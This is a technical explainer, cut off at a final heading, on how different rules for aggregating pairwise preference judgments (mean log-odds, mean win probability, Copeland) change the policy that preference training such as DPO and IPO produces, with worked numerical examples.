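# How the aggregation of pairwise judgments changes what preference training aims at

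## From pairwise judgments to a trained model

A large language model is first trained to predict text. At that point it will continue a question as readily as answer it, so developers train it further, in stages collectively called post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists three: fine-tuning on example answers, fine-tuning on preferences, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Preference fine-tuning is for qualities that are hard to check, such as tone or whether a reply helped the person who asked. It uses pairwise judgments, in which someone reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one.

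A large dataset holds hundreds of thousands of these verdicts, but training needs a single number for each response so that the model can learn to produce responses with high numbers. Several reasonable rules can turn the verdicts into these numbers.

### Judging a pair

Comparisons are popular because they are easy to give. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that people can recognise an acceptable response far more readily than they can write down what makes it acceptable. Similarly, the two language models that acted as judges in *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) were both more accurate when they compared two descriptions of a simulated lander than when they scored each one alone. The stronger judge's scores clustered at 0 and 9, which left half of the pairs tied.

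*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) uses a typical set-up. Participants saw a query with two responses side by side and compared them on a five-point scale, from one being much better, through "about the same", to the other being much better. Much of the training on such judgments uses only which response won. When a model is the judge, it receives the same material in a prompt and is asked for the same kind of verdict.

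The basic quantity is the preference probability, P(y ≻ y'), which is the share of judgments, over people and repetitions, in which response y is preferred to response y' for the same prompt. If a tie counts as half a win for each side, P(y' ≻ y) is 1 − P(y ≻ y'). Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, define it as an average over people alone, so the only randomness is in who answers. Averaging over repetitions as well allows for a person who would answer differently next week. P can't be observed directly. Each judgment is like one toss of a coin with bias P, and many datasets have only a few judgments per pair.

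### Two sources of disagreement

Suppose P(y ≻ y') is 0.7. Every judge might pick y seven times in ten, or seven judges in ten might always pick y while the other three never do. A dataset with one judgment per person looks the same in both cases.

Judges don't always repeat their own judgments. Ten of the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* came back after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called a response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The samples are small (29 comparisons in the "slightly" group), but one would expect close judgments to be less stable.

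Model judges can also give different verdicts on the same pair. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) showed each of 29 pairs to two small OpenAI models 50 times, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict. Many pairs produced no variation, while verdicts on a few split almost evenly. Yagubyan deliberately chose evenly matched responses, so verdicts on ordinary pairs should be more consistent.

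Some of the apparent inconsistency in pairwise verdicts comes from a systematic preference for one position. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) collected every verdict twice, reversing the order of the two texts the second time. GPT-5.4-mini chose the same text both times for 80% of pairs of school reading texts and 73% of pairs of student essays. Among the reading texts, it did so for 96% of the pairs that human ratings placed furthest apart, but only 66% of the closest pairs. When its verdict changed, it had chosen whichever reading text came first in 97% of cases, and whichever essay came second just as often.

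Repeating a question with the responses in the same order would never expose position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) notes that a judge that always chose the first response would pass a repeatability test perfectly. The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and average the results, so that if the verdict changes with the order, each response gets half a win.

Other disagreements persist no matter how often one asks. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual judgments behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which had several annotators per pair. Leaving out pairs on which every annotator had only a slight preference or none, they found that annotators preferred opposite responses in about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. From hand-labelled samples, they traced most of the conflict to factors such as length,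 format, technical level and ambiguous prompts. One annotator may like a 50-word answer and another a 350-word answer, and both are judging correctly. Outright errors in the responses played a part in a minority of cases.

People differ in their values as well as their tastes. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), 15,000 people in five countries chose among responses written to express different values, and their choices varied widely within every country. The paper gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some readers would want a reply that affirms their faith and others a secular one, and neither preference is a mistake that a second look would correct.

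Collecting more judgments per pair averages out each judge's inconsistency. It doesn't resolve lasting disagreements between people, though it does measure them more precisely. Some answers may also express no preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often make up answers on the spot when asked about unfamiliar or value-laden matters, and that developers should check for this before considering how to combine the answers. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from a set of harm ratings, the majority classification flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that clear differences in quality probably do elicit real preferences. No averaging rule can recover a preference the annotator never had, and the comparison of rules below takes the judgments as given.

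### Fitting a reward model

A reward model is a function that assigns each response a single number, its reward r(y), given the prompt. Developers usually build one from a language model by adding a small layer that outputs one number for a whole response. They then need an assumption that links rewards, which nobody can see, to judgments, which they have. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952:

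P(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The curve σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a preference probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only gaps matter, since adding the same constant to every reward changes no probability. Read backwards, the formula makes the gap in reward equal to log(P/(1 − P)), the log-odds of the preference. (Louis Thurstone's older model has a normal curve in place of the logistic one.)

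Training the reward model means adjusting it until the verdicts in the dataset become as probable as possible. For a judgment in which y_w won and y_l lost, the loss is

−log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)).

The loss is 0.31 if the model gives the winner a reward 1 higher than the loser's, and 1.31 if it gives the winner a reward 1 lower. Each training step raises the winner's reward and lowers the loser's in proportion to the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second.

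Suppose the same pair comes up many times and y wins a share P of the judgments. For a reward gap g, the average loss is −P log σ(g) − (1 − P) log(1 − σ(g)). Its derivative with respect to g is σ(g) − P, so the loss is lowest where σ(g) = P. For a single pair, the fitted gap therefore reproduces the preference probability exactly, unless P is 0 or 1.

Rewards become harder to fit to the judgments as the number of responses grows. Ten responses to one prompt form 45 pairs, each with its own preference probability, but there are only nine independent differences between their rewards. Unless the probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry model, no set of rewards can match them all, and the fitted rewards are a compromise.

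### Training the policy

In this setting the language model itself is the policy, written π: for each prompt, a probability distribution over responses. Training starts from a reference policy, π_ref, usually the model as it stood after fine-tuning on example answers. The aim is to choose π so as to maximize

E_π[r(y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The left-hand term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy π has moved from its starting point, π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses drawn from π, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. The penalty strength τ controls how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write β for τ, while Halpern and colleagues use β for 1/τ.

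Suppose one response has reward 1 and another has reward 0, and the reference policy gives each half the time. A policy that gives the better response 90% of the time raises the average reward from 0.5 to 0.9, at a divergence of 0.37 from the reference policy. With τ = 1, the gain in reward exceeds the divergence penalty by only 0.03. With τ = 0.1, it exceeds the penalty by 0.36, and with τ = 2, the penalty is larger than the gain.

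The penalty is needed because the reward model only estimates reward. It was trained on responses much like those of the reference policy, and its estimates become less reliable as the policy moves away from them. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety, since without it the optimal policy would collapse onto a single high-reward answer. Halpern and colleagues observe that when the penalty is weak, a small difference in reward can shift a great deal of probability. A detail in how the rewards were produced can then determine what the model writes.

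Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy without a separate reward model. It expresses the reward as τ · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), up to a constant for each prompt, and substitutes that expression into the Bradley–Terry loss. If the judgments follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, minimizing the DPO loss gives the same policy as reward modelling followed by reinforcement learning.

### Three scores from one set of judgments

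Bradley–Terry fitting is one way to turn preference probabilities into a score for each response. A more transparent way is to average how a response fares against each of its opponents. In training, the opponents come from some distribution μ, often the model's own outputs. Three such averages matter here, and all are cases of one general formula.

- The mean log-odds score averages log(P/(1 − P)) over opponents.
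- The mean win probability averages P itself. It is also known as the Borda score, after the eighteenth-century voting rule of Jean-Charles de Borda.
- The Copeland score is the share of opponents that the response beats by majority, whatever the size of the majority.

Take three responses A, B and C, with invented figures. Judges prefer A to B in 60% of judgments, A to C in 70%, and B to C in 88%. If both opponents count equally, the scores are these:

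| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Mean log-odds | Mean win probability | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 70% | 0.63 | 0.65 | 1 |
| B | 40% | – | 88% | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.5 |
| C | 30% | 12% | – | −1.42 | 0.21 | 0 |

Mean log-odds ranks B first, while mean win probability and Copeland rank A first. They disagree because they give different weight to B's lopsided win over C. On the log-odds scale, 88% becomes 1.99 and 60% only 0.41, so B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. Mean win probability gives the large win less weight, and Copeland counts it the same as any other win. If B's share against C rose to 95%, mean win probability would also rank B first (0.675 against 0.65), and only Copeland would still rank A first. These judges do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. Under that model the odds multiply along a chain, so A's 1.5 to 1 over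 B and B's 7.33 to 1 over C would give A a 92% share against C, rather than the 70% it has.

Response A is a Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers it to each of the other responses. The term comes from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. The theory mostly carries over directly to preference training, with judges as voters and responses as candidates. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) lists where the two differ. Voters in an election rank every candidate on a short, fixed list, while each judge in preference training sees only a few pairs from an unlimited supply of possible responses. The trained model then has to score responses that no one has judged. A response is therefore a Condorcet winner only relative to some set of responses, and it can lose that status when a new response is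 generated.

There may also be no Condorcet winner. Suppose one voter ranks the responses A, B, C, a second B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each voter is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. No rewards can reproduce this cycle, because A would need a higher reward than B, B than C, and C than A. The responses tie under all three scores.

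Switching from one score to another requires no new data. *Joint Consistency* (2026), for instance, ranks candidate answers by Copeland, by a Bradley–Terry fit and by Elo ratings, all from the same stored verdicts. The score used in training can also be changed without new judgments, and the trained model depends on that choice. In the toy case, with a weak enough penalty, a model trained on mean log-odds would mostly answer with B, while a model trained on either of the other scores would mostly answer with A.

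## One formula for the three scores and the policy each implies

All three scores come out of a single objective, which Azar and colleagues call Ψ-preference optimization, or ΨPO. Ψ (the Greek letter psi) is a non-decreasing function that converts each preference probability into a number of points before any averaging. The best policy π is the one that maximizes

E[Ψ(P(y ≻ y'))] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

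where the response y comes from π and its opponent y' from μ. Because Ψ never decreases, winning a larger share of judgments never costs a response points. How many points it gains depends on Ψ.

### Solving for the policy

The opponent distribution μ stays the same whatever the policy does, so one can average over opponents first. That gives each response a fixed number:

score(y) = the average of Ψ(P(y ≻ y')) over opponents y' from μ.

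The objective becomes E_π[score(y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref), which is the reward objective from before with the score in place of the reward. To solve it, write out the KL divergence, divide everything by τ and collect the terms into one logarithm:

Σ π(y) · [score(y)/τ − log(π(y)/π_ref(y))] = Σ π(y) · log[π_ref(y) · exp(score(y)/τ) / π(y)].

The quantity π_ref(y) · exp(score(y)/τ) is positive for every response that the reference policy can produce, but it doesn't add up to 1. Call its sum Z and divide by it to get a proper distribution, π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(score(y)/τ) / Z. The right-hand side is then

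log Z − KL(π ‖ π*).

Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the unique best choice is π = π*. In the usual shorthand,

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(score(y)/τ).

Azar and colleagues include this proof in an appendix and describe the result as well known. It is easiest to read as a ratio between two responses:

π*(y)/π*(y') = [π_ref(y)/π_ref(y')] · exp((score(y) − score(y'))/τ).

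If one response scores τ higher than another, the odds between them are multiplied by e, about 2.72. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the policy, and doubling every score has the same effect as halving τ. In the earlier example of two equally likely responses with rewards 1 and 0, the best policy at τ = 1 gives the better response 73% of the time. Its objective is 0.62, compared with 0.53 for the policy that gave the better response 90% of the time.

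### Three choices of Ψ

With Ψ(P) = log(P/(1 − P)), also called the logit function, the score is the mean log-odds. Azar and colleagues chose this case to connect their objective to existing methods. If the judgments follow the Bradley–Terry model, averaging the log-odds over opponents leaves r(y) minus a constant, so the optimal policy is the one that reward modelling and DPO share. (If the judgments don't follow the model, Bradley–Terry training no longer computes mean log-odds but something closer to the Borda score, according to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026).)

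With Ψ(P) = P, the identity function, the score is the mean win probability.

To get the Copeland score, let Ψ be a step function, with Ψ(P) equal to 1 if P is above 1/2, 0 if it is below, and 1/2 for an exact tie. Azar and colleagues do not consider this function, but it is non-decreasing, so the derivation above still holds. *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (2016) defines the normalized Copeland score by the same kind of average. Some versions, including the one in *Joint Consistency*, subtract losses from wins. If C is the Copeland score, wins minus losses divided by the number of opponents is 2C − 1, so a policy trained on that version at some τ would match one trained on C at τ/2.

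The three functions reward the same result very differently:

| P(y ≻ y') | Log-odds | Identity | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.41 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.999 | 1 |

On the log-odds scale, an improvement from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31 points, the same as an improvement from 50% to 91%. Azar and colleagues suggest that this may be undesirable. With the identity function, the first improvement adds 0.009 points and the second adds 0.41. With the step function, an improvement raises the score only if it crosses 50%.

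One can justify a particular Ψ by saying that it undoes the link function, the curve that turned a difference on some hidden scale into a preference probability. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) read Ψ roughly this way in *MallowsPO*, with the logit undoing the logistic curve, and add that the curve may vary with the prompt. People agree about the answer to "1 + 1 = ?" far more than about the best American city to live in. A single Ψ cannot undo a curve that is steep for one prompt and shallow for the other, so they let Ψ depend on the prompt. In the simplest version, they multiply Ψ by a number specific to each prompt, which amounts to giving every prompt its own τ. The step function has no such justification because it discards the size of every win.

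### A table with three different winners

The toy case in the previous section had two favourites among three scores. With four responses, all three scores can disagree. Suppose judges prefer A to each of B, C and D in 55% of judgments, B to C in 90%, B to D in 60%, and D to C in 99.9%. If the three opponents of each response count equally, the scores are these:

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Mean log-odds | Mean win probability | Copeland |
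|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0.20 | 0.550 | 1 |
| B | 45% | – | 90% | 60% | 0.80 | 0.650 | 0.67 |
| C | 45% | 10% | – | 0.1% | −3.10 | 0.184 | 0 |
| D | 45% | 40% | 99.9% | – | 2.10 | 0.616 | 0.33 |

A narrowly beats each of the others, so it is the Condorcet winner and ranks first under Copeland. B has one narrow loss and two solid wins, and ranks first on mean win probability. D loses to both A and B, but its mean log-odds are far higher than theirs because its near-total victory over C adds 6.91 to the sum, while its two losses together subtract only 0.61.

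Putting these scores into the formula, with a uniform reference policy and τ = 1, gives the optimal policies:

| Response | Policy from mean log-odds | Policy from mean win probability | Policy from Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.5% | 25.9% | 38.5% |
| B | 19.1% | 28.6% | 27.6% |
| C | 0.4% | 17.9% | 14.2% |
| D | 70.0% | 27.6% | 19.8% |

The log-odds policy is by far the most concentrated, partly because the scores are on different scales. Mean log-odds here span more than five points, while the other two scores can never span more than one, so the same τ keeps their policies closer to the reference policy. At τ = 0.1, B's share under mean win probability rises to 48%, A's share under Copeland to 96%, and D's share under log-odds to more than 99.99%. Tuning τ separately for each score could make the policies about equally concentrated, but they would still favour different responses,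 because τ doesn't change the order of the responses when the reference policy is uniform. If the reference policy strongly favours one response, that response can remain the most likely despite a lower score.

Azar and colleagues draw both responses in a pair from μ, so a response is sometimes compared with itself, in which case P = 1/2. In this example, that would shrink every gap between scores by a quarter. D's share under log-odds would fall from 70% to 61%, and no ranking would change.

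To draw level with B on mean log-odds, D must beat C about 95.3% of the time. B and D do equally well against A, so that result cancels. B's odds are 9 to 1 against C and 3 to 2 against D, while D's odds against B are 2 to 3, so D needs odds of 9 × (3/2)² = 20.25 to 1 against C. Below that, B has the highest mean log-odds. Under mean win probability, no result against C could put D first, because even a 100% win rate would bring D only to 0.617, below B's 0.65.

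Perfectly consistent people could have made these judgments, although the judgments look erratic because they are so far from anything the Bradley–Terry model could produce. In one such group of 1,000 people, 599 rank three of the responses B, D, C from best to worst; 300 rank them D, B, C; 100 rank them D, C, B; and one ranks them B, C, D. Of the 1,000, 550 rank A above all three and the other 450 rank it below them, and it doesn't matter which people are in which group. These rankings produce every percentage in the table.

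There is a quick test for whether such a group exists. Someone with a consistent ranking must agree with either one or two of the statements "x over y", "y over z" and "z over x", so the three probabilities, averaged over people, must add up to between 1 and 2. The sum is 0.55 + 0.90 + 0.45 = 1.9 for A, B and C in that order, 1.6 for A, B and D, 1.001 for A, C and D, and 1.301 for B, C and D. Reversing the order gives 3 minus each sum, which is also between 1 and 2, so the table passes. Totschnig, Vasishta and Vetta (2024), in *Matrix Rationalization via Partial Orders*, report that with five or fewer candidates, passing this test guarantees that a suitable group of voters exists. With six or more, a table can pass even when no such group exists. They state the test as a triangle inequality, P(x ≻ z) ≤ P(x ≻ y) + P(y ≻ z), which is equivalent.

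The failure to select the Condorcet winner depends on averaging over a fixed set of opponents as well as on Ψ. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) apply Ψ in a two-player game, where a second policy picks the opponents that are worst for the first. They proved that the game selects the Condorcet winner, whenever there is one, if and only if Ψ(P) is at least Ψ(1/2) when P is above one half and strictly lower than Ψ(1/2) when P is below it. The logit, the identity and the step all meet this condition, so all three would lead to A in the game. If the first policy chose B or D, the second could always respond with A, which beats both. There is no such guarantee against fixed opponents. For mean win probability, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) proved in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that for any fixed μ, there is some set of preferences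 whose Condorcet winner does not score highest.

### When everyone agrees

In the group of 1,000, only one person prefers C to D. Under mean log-odds with a heavy penalty of τ = 10, the optimal policy gives D 30% of the time, not far from its 25% in the reference policy. If that one person switches to preferring D, P(D ≻ C) becomes 1, the log-odds become infinite, and the optimal policy gives D every time, at any finite τ. The same switch would raise D's mean win probability by 0.0003.

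Azar and colleagues make the argument with two responses. If everybody prefers y to y', the Bradley–Terry model can only match the data with an infinite gap in reward, which stays infinite when divided by any τ. The policy then never produces y', even if the reference policy produced it half the time. The penalty restrains the policy less and less as preferences approach unanimity, and at unanimity it has no effect. A small dataset can also show unanimity where none exists. If the true preference probability is 0.8, three independent judgments all favour the better response just over half the time, and a dataset with only those three judgments would show P = 1.

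The trouble arises because the logit is unbounded. If the values of Ψ lie within a range of width R, no two scores can differ by more than R, and training can't change the odds between two responses by more than a factor of exp(R/τ). For the identity and the step, R is 1, so at τ = 10 the factor is at most 1.11, however lopsided the judgments are. A bounded function can still be sensitive to small changes in the judgments. Under the step, a shift from 49.9% to 50.1% raises Ψ by 1.

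Standard preference training, with its separate reward model and logistic loss, still worked on datasets where most pairs have a single verdict and therefore look unanimous. Azar and colleagues attribute this to underfitting. Developers regularize the reward model, so it never reaches the infinite rewards that would fit such data best, and with finite rewards the KL penalty can still constrain the policy. DPO loses this protection because it has no reward model, a point that *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) repeats. Developers can still stop DPO training early, but then the length of the run partly determines how close the policy stays to the reference policy, which τ was supposed to control.

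### Identity preference optimization

As a remedy, Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimization (IPO), which uses the identity as Ψ and so makes mean win probability the target. One could estimate each response's mean win probability and use it as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, but that takes a lot of computation. They wanted a loss that, like DPO's, can be computed directly from recorded verdicts.

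Write a(y) for log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), the amount by which training has raised or lowered a response's log-probability, and h for the difference a(y) − a(y'). According to the ratio formula, the optimal policy satisfies h = (score(y) − score(y'))/τ for every pair. A natural loss is therefore the average squared deviation from this,

E[(h − (score(y) − score(y'))/τ)²],

over pairs drawn from μ. Nobody observes the scores, however. What the dataset holds is a verdict I for each pair, equal to 1 if y won and 0 if it lost. Azar and colleagues proved that replacing the difference in scores with I changes the loss only by a constant, so that both versions have the same minimum.

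This is surprising because the average verdict for a particular pair is P(y ≻ y'), which generally differs from score(y) − score(y'). The two agree only in the aggregate. Expanding the squares gives only one term that involves both the policy and the target, which is the average of h times the target. With the verdict as target, that average is E[a(y) · I] − E[a(y') · I]. Averaging I over opponents gives score(y) in the first part and 1 − score(y') in the second. Since y and y' come from the same distribution, the total is E[a(y) · (2·score(y) − 1)]. With the difference in scores as target, the average is 2·E[a(y) · score(y)] − 2·E[a(y)] · E[score(y)]. The two expressions are equal because E[score(y)], the average win probability, is always 1/2, since every win for one response is a loss for another.

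The proof depends on Ψ being the identity. A single verdict is an unbiased estimate of P, but its log-odds are plus or minus infinity. Applying the step function to a single verdict returns the same verdict, so averaging the results gives P instead of the majority outcome. For the log-odds and step scores, one has to estimate the preference probability before transforming it.

Each judgment enters the loss twice, once from the winner's side with I = 1 and once from the loser's with I = 0. Combining the two gives the sampled loss for IPO,

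(h(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2τ))²,

where y_w is the winner and y_l the loser. Training pushes the winner's advantage over the loser towards 1/(2τ) and no further. At τ = 0.1 the target is 5, and at τ = 1 it is 0.5. DPO's loss, −log σ(τ · h), keeps falling as h grows, so a pair with only one recorded outcome always pulls the two responses further apart.

With two responses and many judgments, DPO's loss is lowest at h = log(P/(1 − P))/τ and IPO's at h = (P − 1/2)/τ. Suppose the reference policy is uniform and τ = 1. At a preference probability of 0.8, DPO's policy gives the better response 80% of the time and IPO's gives it 57% of the time. At P = 1, where everyone prefers that response, the figures are 100% and 62%. Lowering τ can bring IPO's figure as close to 100% as one likes, while DPO's figure at P = 1 is 100% for any τ.

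*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) objects that IPO sets the same target for every pair, which exaggerates close calls and understates clear ones. That is true of a pair with one recorded verdict, because the loss is the same whether the winner would win 51% or 99% of the time. With repeated judgments, opposing verdicts reduce the gap to (P − 1/2)/τ. Even with one verdict per pair, a response's results against many different opponents average out to its mean win probability. The objection is strongest when a response appears in only one or two comparisons, which is common.

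Another weakness is that the loss constrains only the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out, and does not keep either one near its reference probability. Both could lose probability to a third response without increasing the loss. Azar and colleagues' proof that IPO has a unique solution rules this out by assuming that μ covers every response the reference policy can give. Their appendix gives an example where μ covers only two of three responses, and every policy with the right ratio between those two minimizes the loss, whatever probability it gives the third. The assumption fails for language models because a preference dataset covers only a tiny fraction of the responses they can write, so the probabilities of responses outside the data depend on how the network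 generalizes.

### IPO and DPO in experiments

Azar and colleagues compared the two losses on bandit problems, which here means a handful of fixed responses and no prompt. In the first test there were three responses and one verdict for each pair: a over b, b over c, and a over c. They trained for 18,000 steps and repeated every run with ten random seeds. DPO put all its probability on a at every τ they tried. IPO stayed close to the uniform reference policy when τ was large. (At τ = 1 the exact IPO solution is 45% for a, 32% for b and 23% for c.)

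They also looked at a response that never wins a comparison. DPO drove its probability to zero regardless of τ, while under IPO, τ determined how far it fell. They expect this case to be much more common in real data, since many responses in a small dataset appear in only one comparison and lose it.

Their last test used four responses with known preference probabilities. The response y4 beats each of the others 75% of the time, while y1 beats y2 99% of the time but wins only 25% of its comparisons with y3 and y4. At τ = 0.1, IPO favoured y4 and DPO favoured y1. Azar and colleagues attribute DPO's choice to the 99% win, but that can't be the whole explanation. The exact mean log-odds are 1.10 for y4 and 0.80 for y1, and an exact Bradley–Terry fit to the full table also puts y4 first. DPO's preference for y1 must therefore have come from something in the training run, such as which verdicts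 it happened to sample. The table also couldn't have come from a group of people with consistent rankings, because the probabilities that y1 beats y2, y2 beats y3 and y3 beats y1 add up to 0.99 + 0.75 + 0.75 = 2.49, and consistent rankings allow at most 2. The case of A, B, C and D above is better evidence that the choice of Ψ matters, because there the exact scores disagree and people with consistent rankings could hold the preferences.

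The bandit tests show that DPO can ignore τ when it trains for long enough on one-sided data, but it is less clear whether this matters much for language models. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, treat DPO and IPO as members of one family of losses that apply different convex functions to h. (These functions are part of the loss, whereas Ψ acts on preference probabilities.) Their analysis supports the theory. The squared loss recovers mean win probability without any assumption about how the preferences arose, and the logistic loss pushes rewards towards infinity when the data are perfectly separable. But when they trained a language model to summarize text and tuned the penalty strength for each loss, the losses performed about equally well. The best penalty strength varied considerably between losses, so comparing them at a single shared value could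 easily make one look worse than it is.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues report similar results in *MallowsPO*. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, write five answers to each prompt, scored the answers with an existing reward model, and trained on the best and worst. On a benchmark that corrects for answer length, the IPO-trained model had a win rate of 43.4% and the DPO-trained model 42.6%, each with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. Each training pair had a single verdict from a fixed scorer, and DPO should overfit to such one-sided data. Perhaps training ended before the probabilities had moved far towards their limits.

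## When the scores agree and when they pick different responses

In the summarization and chat experiments above, models trained with different losses performed about equally well. One possible reason is that the scores often rank responses in the same order. They always do so under a condition called strong stochastic transitivity.

### A condition that makes every score agree

Strong stochastic transitivity holds if any response y that a majority prefers to y' also does at least as well as y' against every third response z:

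if P(y ≻ y') ≥ 1/2, then P(y ≻ z) ≥ P(y' ≻ z).

The usual definition, as in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026), says that if P(y ≻ y') and P(y' ≻ z) are both at least 1/2, then P(y ≻ z) is at least as large as each of them. The two versions are equivalent.

To see why the scores agree, suppose a majority prefers y to y', and compare how each does against the same opponent, drawn from μ. If the opponent is a third response, y does at least as well as y' by assumption. If the opponent is y', y wins at least half of the judgments, while y' against itself counts as exactly half. If the opponent is y, y gets exactly half and y' gets at most half. So y does at least as well as y' against every opponent. Since Ψ is non-decreasing, y also earns at least as many points against each opponent, and so at least as many on average. Therefore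 score(y) ≥ score(y') for every such Ψ and every μ.

The scores can still produce different ties. Two responses that beat every opponent in μ have the same Copeland score even if one wins by much larger margins. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) uses the same term-by-term comparison to prove the narrower result that, under this condition, a Condorcet winner also has the highest Borda score.

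The proof works only if both responses are compared with the same opponents, including themselves. Suppose judges prefer A to B in 55% of judgments and prefer each of them to C in 90%, and μ draws A 10% of the time, B 80% and C 10%. With self-comparisons counted as half a win, A's mean win probability is 0.58 and B's is 0.535. Without self-comparisons, B scores higher, 0.675 to 0.589, because A is compared mostly with B, while B is compared with the weaker C half the time. If opponents are weighted equally, skipping self-comparisons does not change the ranking.

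Weaker conditions don't guarantee that the scores agree. Moderate stochastic transitivity requires P(y ≻ z) to be at least the smaller of the two probabilities in the chain, and weak stochastic transitivity requires only that it be at least 1/2. The table of A, B, C and D in the previous section satisfies the moderate condition, yet each score has a different winner. If there are no ties and opponents count equally, weak transitivity makes the Copeland score follow the majority order, but it doesn't guarantee that the other two scores do. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) gives a statistical reason to prefer the strong condition. Under it, the error in estimated preference probabilities shrinks roughly as 1/n with the number of items n, while the two weaker conditions do not permit meaningful estimation.

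Every model of the form P(y ≻ y') = F(r(y) − r(y')) with an increasing F satisfies the strong condition. F(0) must be 1/2, so a majority for y over y' means r(y) ≥ r(y'). Subtracting r(z) from both sides and applying F preserves the inequality, so P(y ≻ z) ≥ P(y' ≻ z). This covers the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models, so anyone who only wants a ranking doesn't need to know which of the two models is right.

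### The same order can give different policies

A trained policy depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order. Suppose the judgments follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with rewards of 5, 1 and 0 for A, B and C. The table gives each response's score against the other two. It also gives the optimal policy for each score when the reference policy is uniform and τ is tuned separately for each score so that A gets 80% of the probability.

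| Score | A | B | C | Policy's share for B | Policy's share for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-odds | 4.50 | −1.50 | −3.00 | 12.3% | 7.7% |
| Mean win probability | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Copeland | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 16.6% | 3.4% |

A's lead over B is four times B's lead over C in mean log-odds and 2.6 times in mean win probability, while the two leads are equal under Copeland. Changing τ scales all the gaps by the same factor, so it can't make these policies match. They converge only as τ approaches zero, where all three give A every time, and as τ grows without limit, where all three return to the reference policy.

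### Pooling people who disagree

Even when every judge follows the Bradley–Terry model, their combined judgments can break the condition. Suppose 60% of judges have rewards of 4, 2 and 0 for A, B and C, and the other 40% have rewards of 0, 4 and 2. Averaged over all judges, the probability of preferring A to B is 53.6%, A to C is 63.7%, and B to C is 88.1%. A majority prefers A to B, but B does much better than A against C.

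Most people like A best and the rest like it least, whereas B is everyone's first or second choice. Copeland therefore ranks A first, while B has the higher mean win probability (0.67 to 0.59) and mean log-odds (0.93 to 0.35).

Pooling the judgments of three groups can produce a cycle. If equal groups have rewards of (4, 2, 0), (0, 4, 2) and (2, 0, 4) for responses A, B and C, the pooled judgments favour A over B, B over C and C over A, each with a 59.3% share. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, measure how badly a reward model must fit such data. The differences between a model's rewards around any loop sum to zero, since each reward is added once and subtracted once, but the log-odds around this loop sum to 1.13. In their example, with shares of two thirds, the log-odds sum to 3 log 2, or 2.08. They prove a lower bound on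 the reward model's excess loss that grows with the square of these sums.

A reward model that cannot distinguish two responses also cannot register a preference cycle that includes both. Dong and colleagues tested this on joke ratings and sushi rankings, using increasingly detailed text representations. More detail reduced the loss from confusing different items but increased the loss from preferences that no single reward could fit. The total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

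The same thing can happen with one model as the judge. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a language model's samples can come from several coherent orderings, which produce cycles when pooled. A mixture of Bradley–Terry models can recover the separate orderings.

### Each score as a best fit

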